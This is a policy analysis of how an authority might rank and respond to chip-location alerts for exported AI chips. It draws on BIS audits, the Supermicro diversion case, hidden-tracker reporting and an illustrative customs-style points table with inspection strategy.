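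BIS also chooses its checks less systematically than customs does. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked them in spreadsheets. One specialist looked for transactions 12 months old, and another for transactions up to five years old. Most did not know about or use BIS's own guide to targeting priorities, and none carried out a risk assessment.

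Customs scoring would fix this fault, because it applies the same rules to every shipment and officers can look up which rules a shipment triggered. BIS agreed to set up a systematic process with red flags and trend reports. It refused to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks.

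### False papers and adaptable smugglers

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user, then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on. The defendants are presumed innocent.

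Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment. Like cargo smuggling, the alleged scheme used false documents from a private firm. It also shows that insiders can interfere with a company's own checks. As the buyer's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. Two of the defendants allegedly worked to lift the holds, and one arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would hold most of the location data, so an authority that ranked alerts would depend on their compliance staff to pass the alerts on.

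It is less clear that violations are as rare among chips as among cargo. The State Department runs a similar programme of checks for arms exports, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable. Officials presumably chose many of those cases because they looked risky, so the figure doesn't show how common violations are among all exports. Diverting sites may also be rare even if diverted chips are not, because a single buyer can account for billions of dollars' worth. That would make a ranking more useful, since finding one large site could matter more than finding a hundred small ones.

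### What officials know about each trader

Customs services can look up a trader's past declarations and violations. BIS has licence applications, records of earlier checks and an internal Watch List, which flags applicants for closer screening. Tracking would add a history for each site, because the same chip can answer pings for years, whereas a shipment passes through a port once. A history helps in ranking alerts, except those about new shell companies, which have none.

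BIS has not kept its records well. Officers could not complete 94 of the Russia-related checks, and the companies involved should have gone on the Watch List as a result. Specialists never added 15 of those companies and took more than a year to add another 23. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found similar problems in China and Hong Kong. Of 642 checks that BIS planned there for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in its system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned this from the auditors. A score based on such records would treat some suspicious buyers as if their records were clean.

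### A visit needs another country's consent

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can hold a container at an American port until officers have opened it. BIS can't do that with a server rack in Malaysia. Its specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both before a check, and the inspector arranges the visit through the US embassy and the host government. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted in ten places abroad, and agents flew out from the United States to cover other countries. It recorded 2,988 checks in those two years, or at most about 125 a year for each person posted abroad.

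The 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus ended as follows:

| Rating | Meaning | 2022 | 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The user is following the licence and the rules | 143 | 401 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | Officers found signs of a violation, such as diversion | 2 | 36 | 6% |
| Unverified | Officers could not complete the check | 29 | 65 | 14% |

A check may be unverified because the company refused to cooperate or restricted access, but also because officers could not find the business or trace the goods. In one case the company did not respond and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based.

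BIS adds the last two rows to get almost 20%, which it cites as evidence that its checks work. Counting only the unfavourable results gives a hit rate of 6%. The unverified cases make up the difference, and they are a problem for a customs-style ranking, which needs inspection results to correct its weights. A smuggler has more reason than an honest firm to keep officers out, so these cases probably include more than their share of violations. If analysts dropped them, they would be correcting the weights with too few results from buyers who break the rules.

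Customs faces a milder version of this problem at foreign ports. Host countries carried out 98% of the examinations that CBP's officers there requested, and CBP could still stop a container from being loaded or open it on arrival. BIS instead relies mainly on making the buyer's next purchase harder, partly through its public Unverified List, but it added parties from only 8 of the 94 unverified checks to that list.

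The number of checks in China is especially low. There were 642 in China and Hong Kong over five years, or about 128 a year for all the controlled goods sent there. That is one check for every 14,600 of the roughly 9.35 million exports in the same period, though BIS reasonably objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports, such as farm goods, fall outside its authority or pose little risk. A better ranking would not by itself persuade a government to allow more checks.

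### Weeks to decide instead of hours

EU customs has 24 hours to finish its risk analysis of a container on a long sea route. A chip-tracking alert usually comes after delivery, so officials can gather more evidence before they decide without delaying a shipment.

Suppose an honest site replies too slowly in one of every 50 daily checks. One slow reply would mean little, while ten in a row would almost never happen by chance. A single change in the network could still slow all ten, so officials might ping the site from another landmark or ask the owner for an explanation. Most of these steps take far less effort than a visit, and officials can revise the alert's position in the ranking as the evidence comes in.

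Waiting does more harm when the buyer is still ordering. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. An authority that watched a buyer like that for three weeks could lose thousands of chips. It would need a way to hold new exports to the buyer while it investigated, much as a port holds a container.

### A measurement instead of a statement

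A manifest contains whatever the trader chooses to write, while a ping measures how quickly a chip replies. A quick reply to a landmark in Hong Kong would show that the chip was near there, whatever its owner had declared. Few customs rules produce evidence that strong, so this difference helps considerably in ranking chip alerts.

The evidence is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract it. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers, however, that the key is on the chip and is very small and difficult to remove. A smuggler with the key could leave an ordinary computer at the approved site to answer the pings while the real chip ran in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the quirks of its hardware instead, and their method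 re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

Officials would still have to rely on statements for everything except location, including who owns and uses the chips. The Supermicro indictment alleges that a defendant helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers. A ranking would therefore have to combine precise location measurements with less reliable paperwork, and it should not treat the paperwork as more reliable because the location is precise.

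### Why silence is hard to score

Cargo data have gaps too, but the gap itself usually breaks a rule. If an importer does not file, CBP can hold the container and claim a penalty. When a chip does not report, its owner may have broken no rule.

How strongly silence suggests diversion depends on the site. Suppose that one site in 500 diverts its chips and that 90% of diverting sites go silent for a month. If only 0.5% of honest cloud companies ever go silent for that long, a silent cloud company has about a 27% chance of being a diverter. But among sites where honest operators always keep their machines offline, the chance stays at about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a risk score should not add the same number of points for silence at every site. A chip-tracking authority would have trouble setting the right points for each kind of site because it would start with no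 record of past silences.

The Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits as an alternative to pings, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents as protection for offline data centres. Audits solve the problem for honest owners, but they use up inspections. IAPS suggests that BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of the work, though no such scheme exists yet. Auditors could also direct video walkthroughs, which cost less than visits but are easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage.

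Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, plans to go further with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, Newsroom America reports. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. Unplugging a chip to hide it would then have a downside for the smuggler, unless the licence check could be bypassed.

### Many chips at one address

When a power cut stops 5,000 chips in a data centre from reporting, the authority may receive 5,000 alerts about one event. A ranking that counted each alert as separate evidence and added points for it would push the site to the top of the list for no good reason. Customs has a simpler version of this problem when one shipment fills several containers, and CBP deals with it by scoring the shipment as a whole.

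Scoring whole sites would turn the same feature into an advantage. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips and each has a 1% chance of being silent because of a fault of its own. About ten should be silent at any time, and rarely more than 20. If 40 are silent, they probably have a common cause. If those 40 are in the same racks, the cause could be a failed switch or a sale, and officials could ask the owner which it was.

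Chips at one site also tell inspectors less than the same number spread across many sites. If *m* is the number of chips checked at each site and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, a sample of *n* chips is worth only about:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Owners who divert chips will often divert most of them, so the results for chips at the same site are likely to be correlated. If that correlation, *ρ*, is 0.9, checking 100 chips at each of ten sites gives about as much information as checking 11 independent chips. An authority that reported these 1,000 chips as a random sample would overstate its evidence, because they came from only ten owners.

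### Diversion after delivery

The Supermicro servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, and only then to China. The documents for the early legs could have been accurate about the goods, the weight and the route, and false only about the final user. In that case, customs rules that look for strange routes or vague descriptions would have had little to flag. The last leg would appear, if at all, in another country's customs records. This weakens the case for copying customs rules but strengthens the case for pings, which can show where a chip is after customs officials last see it.

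Pings also have a gap, because diverted servers may go straight from a warehouse to China without being plugged in at the approved site, which would leave the authority no earlier location to compare. A rule borrowed from cargo could cover part of this gap by flagging buyers who order more servers than their data centres can hold. The US government plans a similar check for tariff evasion, which would look for factories that export more than they can make. The false leases in the Supermicro case would have been aimed at defeating this kind of check.

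### Trackers hidden in shipments

American authorities have already combined cargo targeting with chip tracking. In August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that they had secretly placed location devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server trade said they knew of it. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. The sources said BIS is typically involved.

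Here officials chose the suspicious shipments first and tracked only those, whereas under the Chip Security Act all covered chips abroad would be tracked and officials would choose among the alerts. Selective tracking needs few devices and produces few false alerts, but officials learn nothing about shipments they did not suspect. Customs targeting without random inspections has the same weakness.

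Smugglers have adapted to tracking. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. In a criminal case that month, an affidavit quoted a message telling one defendant to look carefully for a tracker. A smuggler can easily throw away a tracker in the packaging but not a key built into the chip, though they can still unplug the chip.

The law also limits how widely agents can use hidden devices. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, tracking a private company's shipment requires a warrant or the company's consent. A Reuters source said that agents sometimes rely on administrative approval instead, but that a warrant makes the evidence easier to use in court. Reason, a libertarian magazine, sees the tracking as an admission that the export controls are failing. It at least suggests that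 officials did not trust the paperwork. Reuters could not establish how often agents had used trackers on chips, so people outside government cannot tell how well they worked.

### Should site inspections be periodic or random?

The Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the mechanisms the Commerce Department could require. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not require random visits. Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice because otherwise a company can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors use such visits alongside scheduled ones.

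The Supermicro case supports the worry about advance notice. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department check that December. Surveillance cameras recorded a defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial numbers before the check. An unannounced visit would have given them less time to prepare.

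Periodic audits also have advantages. They reach every site eventually, owners can plan for them, and they fit the practice of notifying foreign governments. They also suit offline data centres, where the owner may need to arrange access. The word "periodic" would still allow Commerce to require one audit a year on a date that the owner does not know.

Choosing sites at random lets an authority estimate how much diversion its ranking misses, even if owners get two weeks' warning. Short notice makes staging harder, including at sites chosen for their scores. Inspectors could also test the servers instead of reading their labels. A replica that does not work cannot sign a reply with a chip's key, so a connected test would expose it even if the owner knew the date. For a customs-style ranking, the best use of a few visits would probably be to pick some sites at random, give all sites as little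 notice as the host country allows, and require signed replies from the chips.

### The case that tracking is unworkable

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that chip tracking would produce little useful information and could do harm. He gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. Its location alone would not show which. He is right about that, and chips at a site with the wrong user could pass every ping. But a ping can show that a chip approved for Singapore is no longer there, which would give officials a lead they could not get from the export papers.

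Hoefer also expects smugglers to send pings through proxy networks or disable them with relative ease. Proxies would add delay, so they could not make a distant chip look close. AI Frontiers points out that deliberate slowing would leave a large area in which the chip could be, which is itself a reason to investigate. Disabling a chip's connection is easy, and the reply to that objection is weaker because it depends on officials telling suspicious silence from innocent silence.

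Hoefer warns of a cybersecurity risk, that a tracking system could broadcast sensitive locations. Ten days before Hoefer's article appeared, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that pings would reveal only a customer's rough location and nothing about its work. His point addresses the concern about spying on data better than the concern about software flaws, which any new feature can introduce.

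Hoefer's objection about cost bears most directly on ranking. He thinks responsible companies would spend time and money reporting false positives while practised smugglers carried on. The base-rate arithmetic supports part of this, since even a good system could produce about eleven false alerts for every real one. Ranking would reduce the number of alerts officials had to chase, but companies would still have to answer questions. Feldgoise argues in Tavenner's interview that tracking would also force smugglers to spend money on evading it, though he says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

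Hoefer would rather see better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and stronger end-use checks. Those measures would supply the information that pings lack, so an authority could use them alongside pings. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether technical controls can replace institutional enforcement. BIS's record suggests that they cannot. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which IAPS thinks would still leave it short of resources.

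## How would a customs-style ranking of chip alerts work?

An authority could score each chip-tracking alert by adding points for how the site's chips respond to pings, how they got there and who bought them. It would ask every owner for an explanation, then send most of its inspectors to the highest-scoring sites and the rest to randomly chosen sites. No government uses the design below, and its weights, cut-offs and deadlines are invented for illustration. Its procedures follow customs practice, and most of its rules adapt red flags that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already tells exporters to watch for.

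### Scoring by site and counting by buyer

Each site gets one score, however many of its chips raise alerts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a technique that would suit this approach, in which machines at one site keep checking that their neighbours are still there. A smuggler who took only some of the machines would break up the group, though the checks do not show where the group is. If any one machine also answered a ping, officials would know roughly where all of them were.

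Some diversion can be detected only by comparing the number of chips a buyer imported with the total found across all its sites. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips across the company's sites. Officials who visited only one site could have found everything in order and had no reason to ask about the missing chips, which number about 50,000. Those chips may have an innocent explanation, such as being in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that the company diverted none of them.

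### Matching cargo data to chip data

Most of the fields that customs scores have an equivalent for chips, although several different organisations hold the data:

| Cargo data | Chip equivalent | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Consignee | Buyer, end user and ultimate owner | US export filings, BIS licences, company registries |
| Routing | Freight forwarders and transit countries | Export filings, other countries' trade records, couriers |
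| Goods code | Chip model and quantity | Export filings, licences, sellers' invoices |
| Container number | The chip's serial number or key | Chip designers and server makers |
| Container status messages | Ping history | Companies, unless the Commerce Department keeps its own record |
| Trader's compliance record | Results of earlier end-use checks | BIS |

The US export filing is called Electronic Export Information. eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, the official text of the rules, requires exporters to give the name and address of the "ultimate consignee" and classify it as a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller or other/unknown. They must also give the country of ultimate destination, the goods code, the quantity and value, and whether either party owns 10% or more of the other. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs rules, also lists the intermediate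 consignee and the export control number, where these apply.

An accurate filing can still leave out who will use the chips. If a foreign reseller buys them for stock, the rules treat the reseller as the ultimate consignee. Under the rules, exporters should also take special care before naming Hong Kong, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or five other places as the final destination, because American goods often pass through them on the way elsewhere.

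According to the eCFR, the export filing has fields for a vehicle's identification number and title but none for a chip's serial number, so officials cannot tell from it which buyer received a particular chip. The seller's records can show this, and IAPS recommends combining pings with a central chip registry. Without a registry, officials responding to an alert would first have to find out which company bought the chip.

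Export filings also cover only goods that leave the United States, but licences can fill part of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries covers direct exports, re-exports and transfers within those countries. Sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters need no licence, but the seller has to report them. In both cases, officials should have a record of the buyer even when chips go straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia.

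Ping histories would probably be the hardest records to obtain. Officials would need several months of a site's ping history to score an alert, because they can't recognise an unusual silence without knowing how often the site normally goes silent. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program, announced in December 2025, could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the program could prevent smuggling.

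### What trade and company records can reveal

*Covert Compute*, a C4ADS report (Kondi 2026), combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. Besides the 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, it found purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026.

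C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a contract, awarded by a state institute called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, that included four Nvidia A100 chips. These chips have needed an export licence for China since October 2022. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor, and corporate records indicate that it belongs to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked conglomerate. Buyers often hide such chips inside large orders for many products, so a rule that flagged only large chip orders would miss them.

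Combining several records can reveal a link that none of them shows alone. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, began with shipments of eight and 16 A100 chips that Etron Vietnam Technologies sent to Elb International in Hong Kong in 2024. Information from a trade association linked the Vietnamese sender to a Chinese company, ETRON Global, and a press article identified Elb as a subsidiary of Shanghai-listed Suzhou Etron Technologies. The chips had apparently moved between parts of one Chinese group. A check on company age would not have flagged Elb, because the Hong Kong company registry dated it to 2019, three years before the export controls.

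C4ADS also searched trade records for a New York Times investigation. The records appeared to show a Vietnamese company importing servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan, and the same company sent out similar hardware. They do not prove that it sent out the same servers it had imported, but they would justify asking the company where its imports were.

Kondi counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and concludes that the findings almost certainly understate the trade. The 56 chips are far fewer than Epoch AI's lowest estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents. A match in trade data should therefore add many points to an alert's score, but the lack of a match should not subtract any.

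Ownership records may not show who ultimately controls a buyer. Fulcrum, a Singapore-based commentary site, describes Chinese technology firms that hold their subsidiaries through layers of companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, and that often reorganise them. Ownership can decide whether a sale is legal, because under guidance from BIS (2026) a buyer outside China can need a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. An unidentified owner is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed Chinese parent.

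### A points table with ten rules

The table has three groups of rules. As in the American cargo system, the score is the sum of the points for all the rules that fire.

| Group | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Location signal | A quick reply to a landmark shows that a chip is outside its approved country | 100 |
| Location signal | One chip identity answers from two places | 60 |
| Location signal | Many more chips are silent than is normal for this site | 40 |
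| Location signal | For a week, replies have been too slow to confirm the approved site | 25 |
| Trade data | Records show the buyer or an affiliate sending similar hardware to China or Hong Kong | 50 |
| Trade data | The buyer has more chips than its sites can power, cool or hold | 35 |
| Trade data | The recipient has no evident use for the chips and names no end user | 20 |
| Customer | The ultimate owner is in China or another arms-embargoed country, or officials cannot identify the owner | 30 |
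| Customer | The company dates from after October 2022 | 15 |
| Customer | Inspectors have tested chips at the site in the past two years and found no problem | −20 |

A score below 50 is low, 50 to 99 is medium, and 100 or more is high. Officials would adjust the upper cut-off so that the high band held only a little more work than their inspectors could do.

Several rules come from BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It tells exporters to be wary if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers it ordered. It also tells them to check whether a customer was founded after October 2022, when the controls began, and where its ultimate parent is based. An older warning sign is a mismatch between the product and the buyer's business. BIS gives the example of a small bakery ordering several lasers,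 and Epoch AI lists a diversion case involving a realtor and 400 A100 chips. BIS wrote these warnings for companies deciding whether to sell, and nobody has tested how well they rank alerts about chips already delivered.

The age rule adds few points because many honest AI cloud companies are also young. The quick-reply rule adds the most because it relies on the speed of light instead of paperwork. That rule alone puts a site in the high band unless the site has earned the deduction for a clean inspection, so an officer should treat any quick reply as high whatever the total.

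The deduction resembles the lower scores that American customs gives to trusted traders, but a company can earn it only through an inspection. BIS approves some data-centre operators in advance. As of August 2026, an operator could qualify with either a demonstrated record of security and compliance or a credible plan for one, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. A plan would not earn the deduction here. Size would not earn it either, because Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia when American and Singaporean officials began looking into it, according to Tom's Hardware.

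Government buyers would get no automatic deduction from their risk score. Tom's Hardware relays an allegation that people tied to Supermicro used a Thai government entity to send servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty in the main case.

No alert rule covers who rents the chips, because pings can't show it. The November rule requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power (roughly 2,500 Nvidia H100s) to companies with Chinese parents. An operator that broke the November rule would not trigger an alert.

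### Scoring two alerts

The first hypothetical alert concerns an established cloud operator in Malaysia with 5,000 chips. In one hall, 640 chips have not responded for three weeks, while the rest are responding normally. Inspectors tested chips at the site last year and found no problem.

The other alert comes from a reseller that opened in 2025 just across the strait from Singapore. It has 512 H100 chips in 64 servers. Its chips used to answer the Singapore landmark in 3 milliseconds, which put them within 300 km. For the past week they have taken 30 milliseconds, which could mean a poor connection in Malaysia or that the chips are in Hong Kong. The servers would draw about 640 kilowatts before cooling, but the reseller's unit has a supply of only 200 kilowatts. The reseller has not named an end user, and its owner is a holding company that officials can't trace.

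| Rule | Established operator | New reseller |
|---|---|---|
| More silent chips than normal | 40 | |
| Replies too slow to confirm the site | | 25 |
| More chips than the site can power | | 35 |
| No evident use and no named end user | | 20 |
| Owner in a listed country or not identified | | 30 |
| Company dates from after October 2022 | | 15 |
| Recent inspection with no problem | −20 | |
| **Total** | **20 (low)** | **125 (high)** |

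The ranking puts the reseller's slow reply above the block of silent chips, although the silence looks more alarming from the pings alone. Only 25 of the reseller's 125 points come from its location signal. The other 100 come from facts that officials could have known before the chips left the factory, so the score is also a reason to ask how the sale went through.

An honest young reseller could score many of the same points because it is new and badly documented. If it named its end user and its owner, and neither raised a concern, its score would fall by 50 points to 75, in the medium band. Officials would next want an explanation for the shortage of power.

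The score measures suspicion but not the number of chips involved, so an operator with 20,000 silent chips would get the same 20 points as the one with 640. Officials could sort alerts within each band by number of chips and require an officer to review any alert involving more than 5,000, even in the low band.

### Forty visits for 218 alerts

In the invented example of 10,000 sites, pings raised 218 alerts, of which 18 were real. Suppose a similar batch arrives every quarter and inspectors can visit 40 sites per batch. That would be 160 visits a year, or about 9% of the end-use checks that BIS made in fiscal year 2025 for all controlled goods.

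Suppose also that the points table puts 50 alerts in the high band and that 12 of them are real. The other 168 alerts include the remaining six. Officials could use their 40 visits in three ways:

| Where the visits go | Calculation | Diverting sites found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 in the high band | 40 × 12/50 | 9.6 |
| 32 in the high band, 8 at random from the other 168 | 32 × 12/50 + 8 × 6/168 | 8.0 |
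| All 40 at random from the 218 | 40 × 18/218 | 3.3 |

The ranking finds nearly three times as many diverting sites as visits chosen at random would, assuming 12 of the 18 real alerts reach the high band. In the 2012 audit of American cargo targeting, a high score raised the odds of a threat only about 1.75 times. If the chip score were no better, the high band would contain about seven real alerts, and 40 visits there would find 5.4 diverting sites.

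Making eight visits at random reduces the number of diverting sites found by about 1.6 a quarter. The random visits are meant to show whether real alerts are ending up in the lower bands, but they do this slowly. After a year, officials would have made 32 of them. If none had found a diverting site, up to about 9% of the alerts in the lower bands, or 15 of the 168 in each batch, could still be real. So the ranking might be catching nearly every real alert, or fewer than half. If six of the 168 were real, there would be almost a one-in-three chance that a year of random visits would find no diverting site.

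Managers might then conclude that the random visits were a waste, although visits to the high band could never show which alerts the table scores too low.

Random visits to alerts also give inspectors no information about sites that raise no alert. In the example, two of the 9,782 sites without alerts are diverting chips, so inspectors would need about 4,900 random visits on average to find one. They would have to rely on tips, company records and ordinary end-use checks to find such sites.

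### Four stages of response

Most alerts should never need a visit. IAPS suggests using pings as the first line of detection and turning to video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The design has four stages:

| Stage | What officials do | What could close the case | What moves it to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat ping and question | Ping from other landmarks and ask the owner for an explanation | The chips answer from the approved site, or outside evidence confirms an outage | No answer in ten working days, or an answer that does not fit the pings |
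| 2. Documents | Ask for the lease, power bills, delivery receipts, serial numbers and the end user's name | The papers agree with one another and with outside records | Contradictions or a refusal |
| 3. Site visit | Pick racks on arrival and have the chips sign replies | The chips are there and answer | Missing chips, replicas or no access |
| 4. Hold on exports | Stop further sales to the buyer and open an investigation | The owner accounts for every chip | |

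An alert in any band starts at stage 1 and moves up if it goes unanswered, whatever its score. The first two stages resemble the EU's requests for information, and the last resembles its "do not load" message. The stages also follow what BIS asks exporters to do when they notice a red flag, which is to inquire, reassess, and then either drop the deal or report it and wait.

The Malaysian operator's case would probably close at stage 1. The operator replies that it is replacing the cooling in one hall and sends the contractor's work order. Four weeks later, the 640 chips respond again. If they still did not respond, officials would ask for their serial numbers and visit the site.

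For the reseller, officials ping the chips from a landmark in Hong Kong. If a reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of Hong Kong, so it cannot be in Malaysia. The quick-reply rule adds 100 points and the case goes straight to investigators. If replies to every landmark are slow, officials know little more than before and ask for the lease and the power bills. BIS already recommends that exporters get a written statement from the data centre confirming that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. Officials could check this statement against the power company's records.

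The first two stages take little effort and could improve the results more than better weights would. Suppose they clear 20 of the 38 false alerts in the high band. Only 30 alerts would remain, 12 of them real. Inspectors could visit all 30, find all 12 diverting sites and have ten visits left for random checks. If forged papers led officials to clear two real alerts, inspectors would still find ten diverting sites, slightly more than the 9.6 they would find without these stages. Officials should keep cleared alerts in the random draw, because otherwise nobody would find out which explanations were false.

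The hold comes last because it does the most damage to an honest buyer. Officials should impose it earlier when a high-scoring buyer has a large order pending. The Supermicro case is a precedent. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment became public. An early hold could expire after 30 days unless a senior official renewed it and gave reasons.

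If a sale needs a licence, BIS can delay issuing it. For buyers with American headquarters that are exempt from the new licences, BIS would need a different tool, such as a direct order to the seller.

### When officers may override the score

An officer may know something that the score leaves out. The Malaysian alert might come on the day of a regional power failure, or an informant might name the operator. Officers could move an alert up or down, but they would have to choose a reason from a fixed list and add a sentence of explanation:

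- A confirmed outage or a fault at a landmark explains the signal
- Inspectors recently tested the same chips
- Officials have intelligence that the data do not include
- The host government refused a visit
- No inspector was available

The last two reasons are not evidence about the risk. If officers recorded them the same way as a judgement that the site was safe, analysts would later treat unvisited sites as safe. These cases should stay open, with the result "unverified". EU auditors ran into this problem with customs overrides that had no written reason.

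A second official would have to approve removing any alert from the high band. Nobody could override the random draw. If a host government refused a visit to a randomly chosen site, officials would record the refusal and not substitute an easier site.

### Testing new weights against old

The first weights would be guesses, and officials would need a schedule for replacing them:

| When | What officials do |
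|---|---|
| Before launch | Score mock alerts based on known smuggling cases |
| After a tip | Add a rule at once, with an end date 90 days later |
| Every quarter | Score every alert under both the current and the proposed weights, and visit some sites where the two disagree |
| Every year | Adopt the proposed weights if they have found more diversion per visit |
| After two quarters below target | Review all the weights without waiting for the end of the year |

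The Hao Global case would make a good mock alert. In its first deal, according to The Wire China, the company paid Lenovo $10.8 million in October 2024 for 60 boards, each with room for up to eight H100 chips. Hao Global said the boards were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier took them from North Carolina to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. If the chips had answered pings in Shenzhen, the quick-reply rule would have caught them. If their new owner had kept them offline, the table would have had no foreign buyer and no approved site abroad to score. Officials would learn that they also need data on large sales inside the United States.

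Once results come in, officials can base a rule's points on evidence. One common method gives a fixed number of points each time a rule doubles the odds of diversion. With 20 points for each doubling:

points = 20 × log₂(share of diverting sites where the rule fires ÷ share of innocent sites where it fires)

Suppose a year's 160 visits find 32 diverting sites and 128 innocent ones. If the age rule fired at 24 of the diverting sites (75%) and 64 of the innocent ones (50%), the ratio is 1.5 and the rule should get about 12 points, slightly fewer than its current 15. The formula assumes that rules fire independently, so officials would have to merge rules with a common cause or reduce their points. Analysts would also have to give each random visit more weight, because most visits went to sites that the table already ranked high.

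The same bias affects a comparison between two sets of weights. About 31 of the 32 finds would come from the current high band, because that is where inspectors looked, so the current weights would seem almost perfect. Visiting sites where the two sets disagree would make the comparison fairer. Each quarter, eight of the 32 high-band visits could go to sites that only the current weights rank high, and another eight to sites that only the proposed weights rank high. After a year, each group would have had 32 visits. Nine finds in the proposed weights' group and five in the current weights' group would be encouraging, but could still be luck. Officials might need two or three years to justify a small change.

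### Signs that the ranking is failing

The clearest sign that the score was failing would be random visits finding diversion about as often as visits to the high band. The score would then be no better than chance, and officials should stop relying on it until they found out why. Random visits would rarely find diversion, so two finds from them in one quarter would be enough to start a review.

Scores that bunch just below a cut-off would suggest that buyers had learned the rules. If 30 alerts scored between 90 and 99 and only three between 80 and 89, someone might be telling resellers which documents to supply. A rising share of unverified visits would also be a bad sign, especially if most were in one country, because smugglers might have found a government that refuses inspectors. Officials should also check whether inspectors keep visiting the same few buyers and never visit others.

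If the number of alerts falls, smugglers may have given up or may have learned to keep chips offline. To help tell which, analysts could look for evidence outside the tracking system, for example by repeating C4ADS's search of Chinese procurement contracts every six months. If alerts fell by half while universities in China kept buying as many restricted chips as before, smugglers would more likely have found a way around the pings than given up.
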